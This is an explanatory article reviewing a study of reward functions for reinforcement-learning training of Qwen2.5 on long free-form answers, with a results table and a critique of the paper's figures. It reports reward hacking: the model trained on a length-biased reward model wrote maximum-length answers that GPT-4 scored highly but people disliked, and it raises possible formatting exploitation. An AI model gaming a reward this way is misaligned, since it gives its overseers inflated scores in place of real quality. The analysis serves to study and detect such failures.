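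In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared four rewards for answers averaging 185 words: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a general reward model that rates an answer without a reference, and PrefBERT, their own small model with 150 million parameters. PrefBERT reads the reference and the candidate together and predicts a quality rating. They trained it on about 19,000 examples with ratings from 1 to 5, which they describe as human ratings.

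The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, with each reward. GPT-4 rated the answers to the test prompts, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 of those prompts without seeing the models' names. The table shows the results for the version with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | GPT-4's average rating (of 5) | People's average rating (of 5) | Average length in words |
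|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the answers lower after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. The drop was larger for the version with 1.5 billion parameters, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore. People saw almost no change in the larger version. Training can also exploit a faulty reward, as it did with the general reward model, which favored longer answers. By step 60, the model trained on it was writing the longest answers the software allowed. GPT-4 rated these answers highly, but people disliked them.

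The human evidence for PrefBERT is weaker than it appears in the table, because the raters had developed PrefBERT themselves. The published figures are also inconsistent. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 can't be the average of its ratings on the three sets of prompts (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), because it is lower than all of them. If the separate ratings are correct, PrefBERT's lead over the original model is about twice as large as the overall ratings show.

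Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore worked poorly because their rewards barely changed during training, but a narrow range should not matter much by itself. Their training method compares four answers to the same prompt, subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 have the same effect as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The more serious problem is that small differences in wording can put the answers in the wrong order, and the method gives those differences as much weight as large ones.

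*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives an example of this. The prompt asked for 66 words about a petition to save a television series. One answer had 688 words and a human rating of 1, and the other had 58 words and a human rating of 4. BERTScore gave the long answer 0.82 and the short one 0.80, so it would have rewarded the worse answer more. ROUGE-L ranked them correctly, but by a small margin, with 0.08 for the short answer and 0.06 for the long one. PrefBERT gave the short answer 0.82 and the long one 0.45.

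PrefBERT may also have faults that longer training would exploit. The model trained on it used Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% for the original model. The raters often found its answers easier to read, but a reward that favors formatting could also raise the score of a poor answer. A team that trains on any automatic score therefore needs a separate check, such as having experts regularly rate a new sample of answers. It should stop training if the reward keeps rising but the experts' ratings do not.
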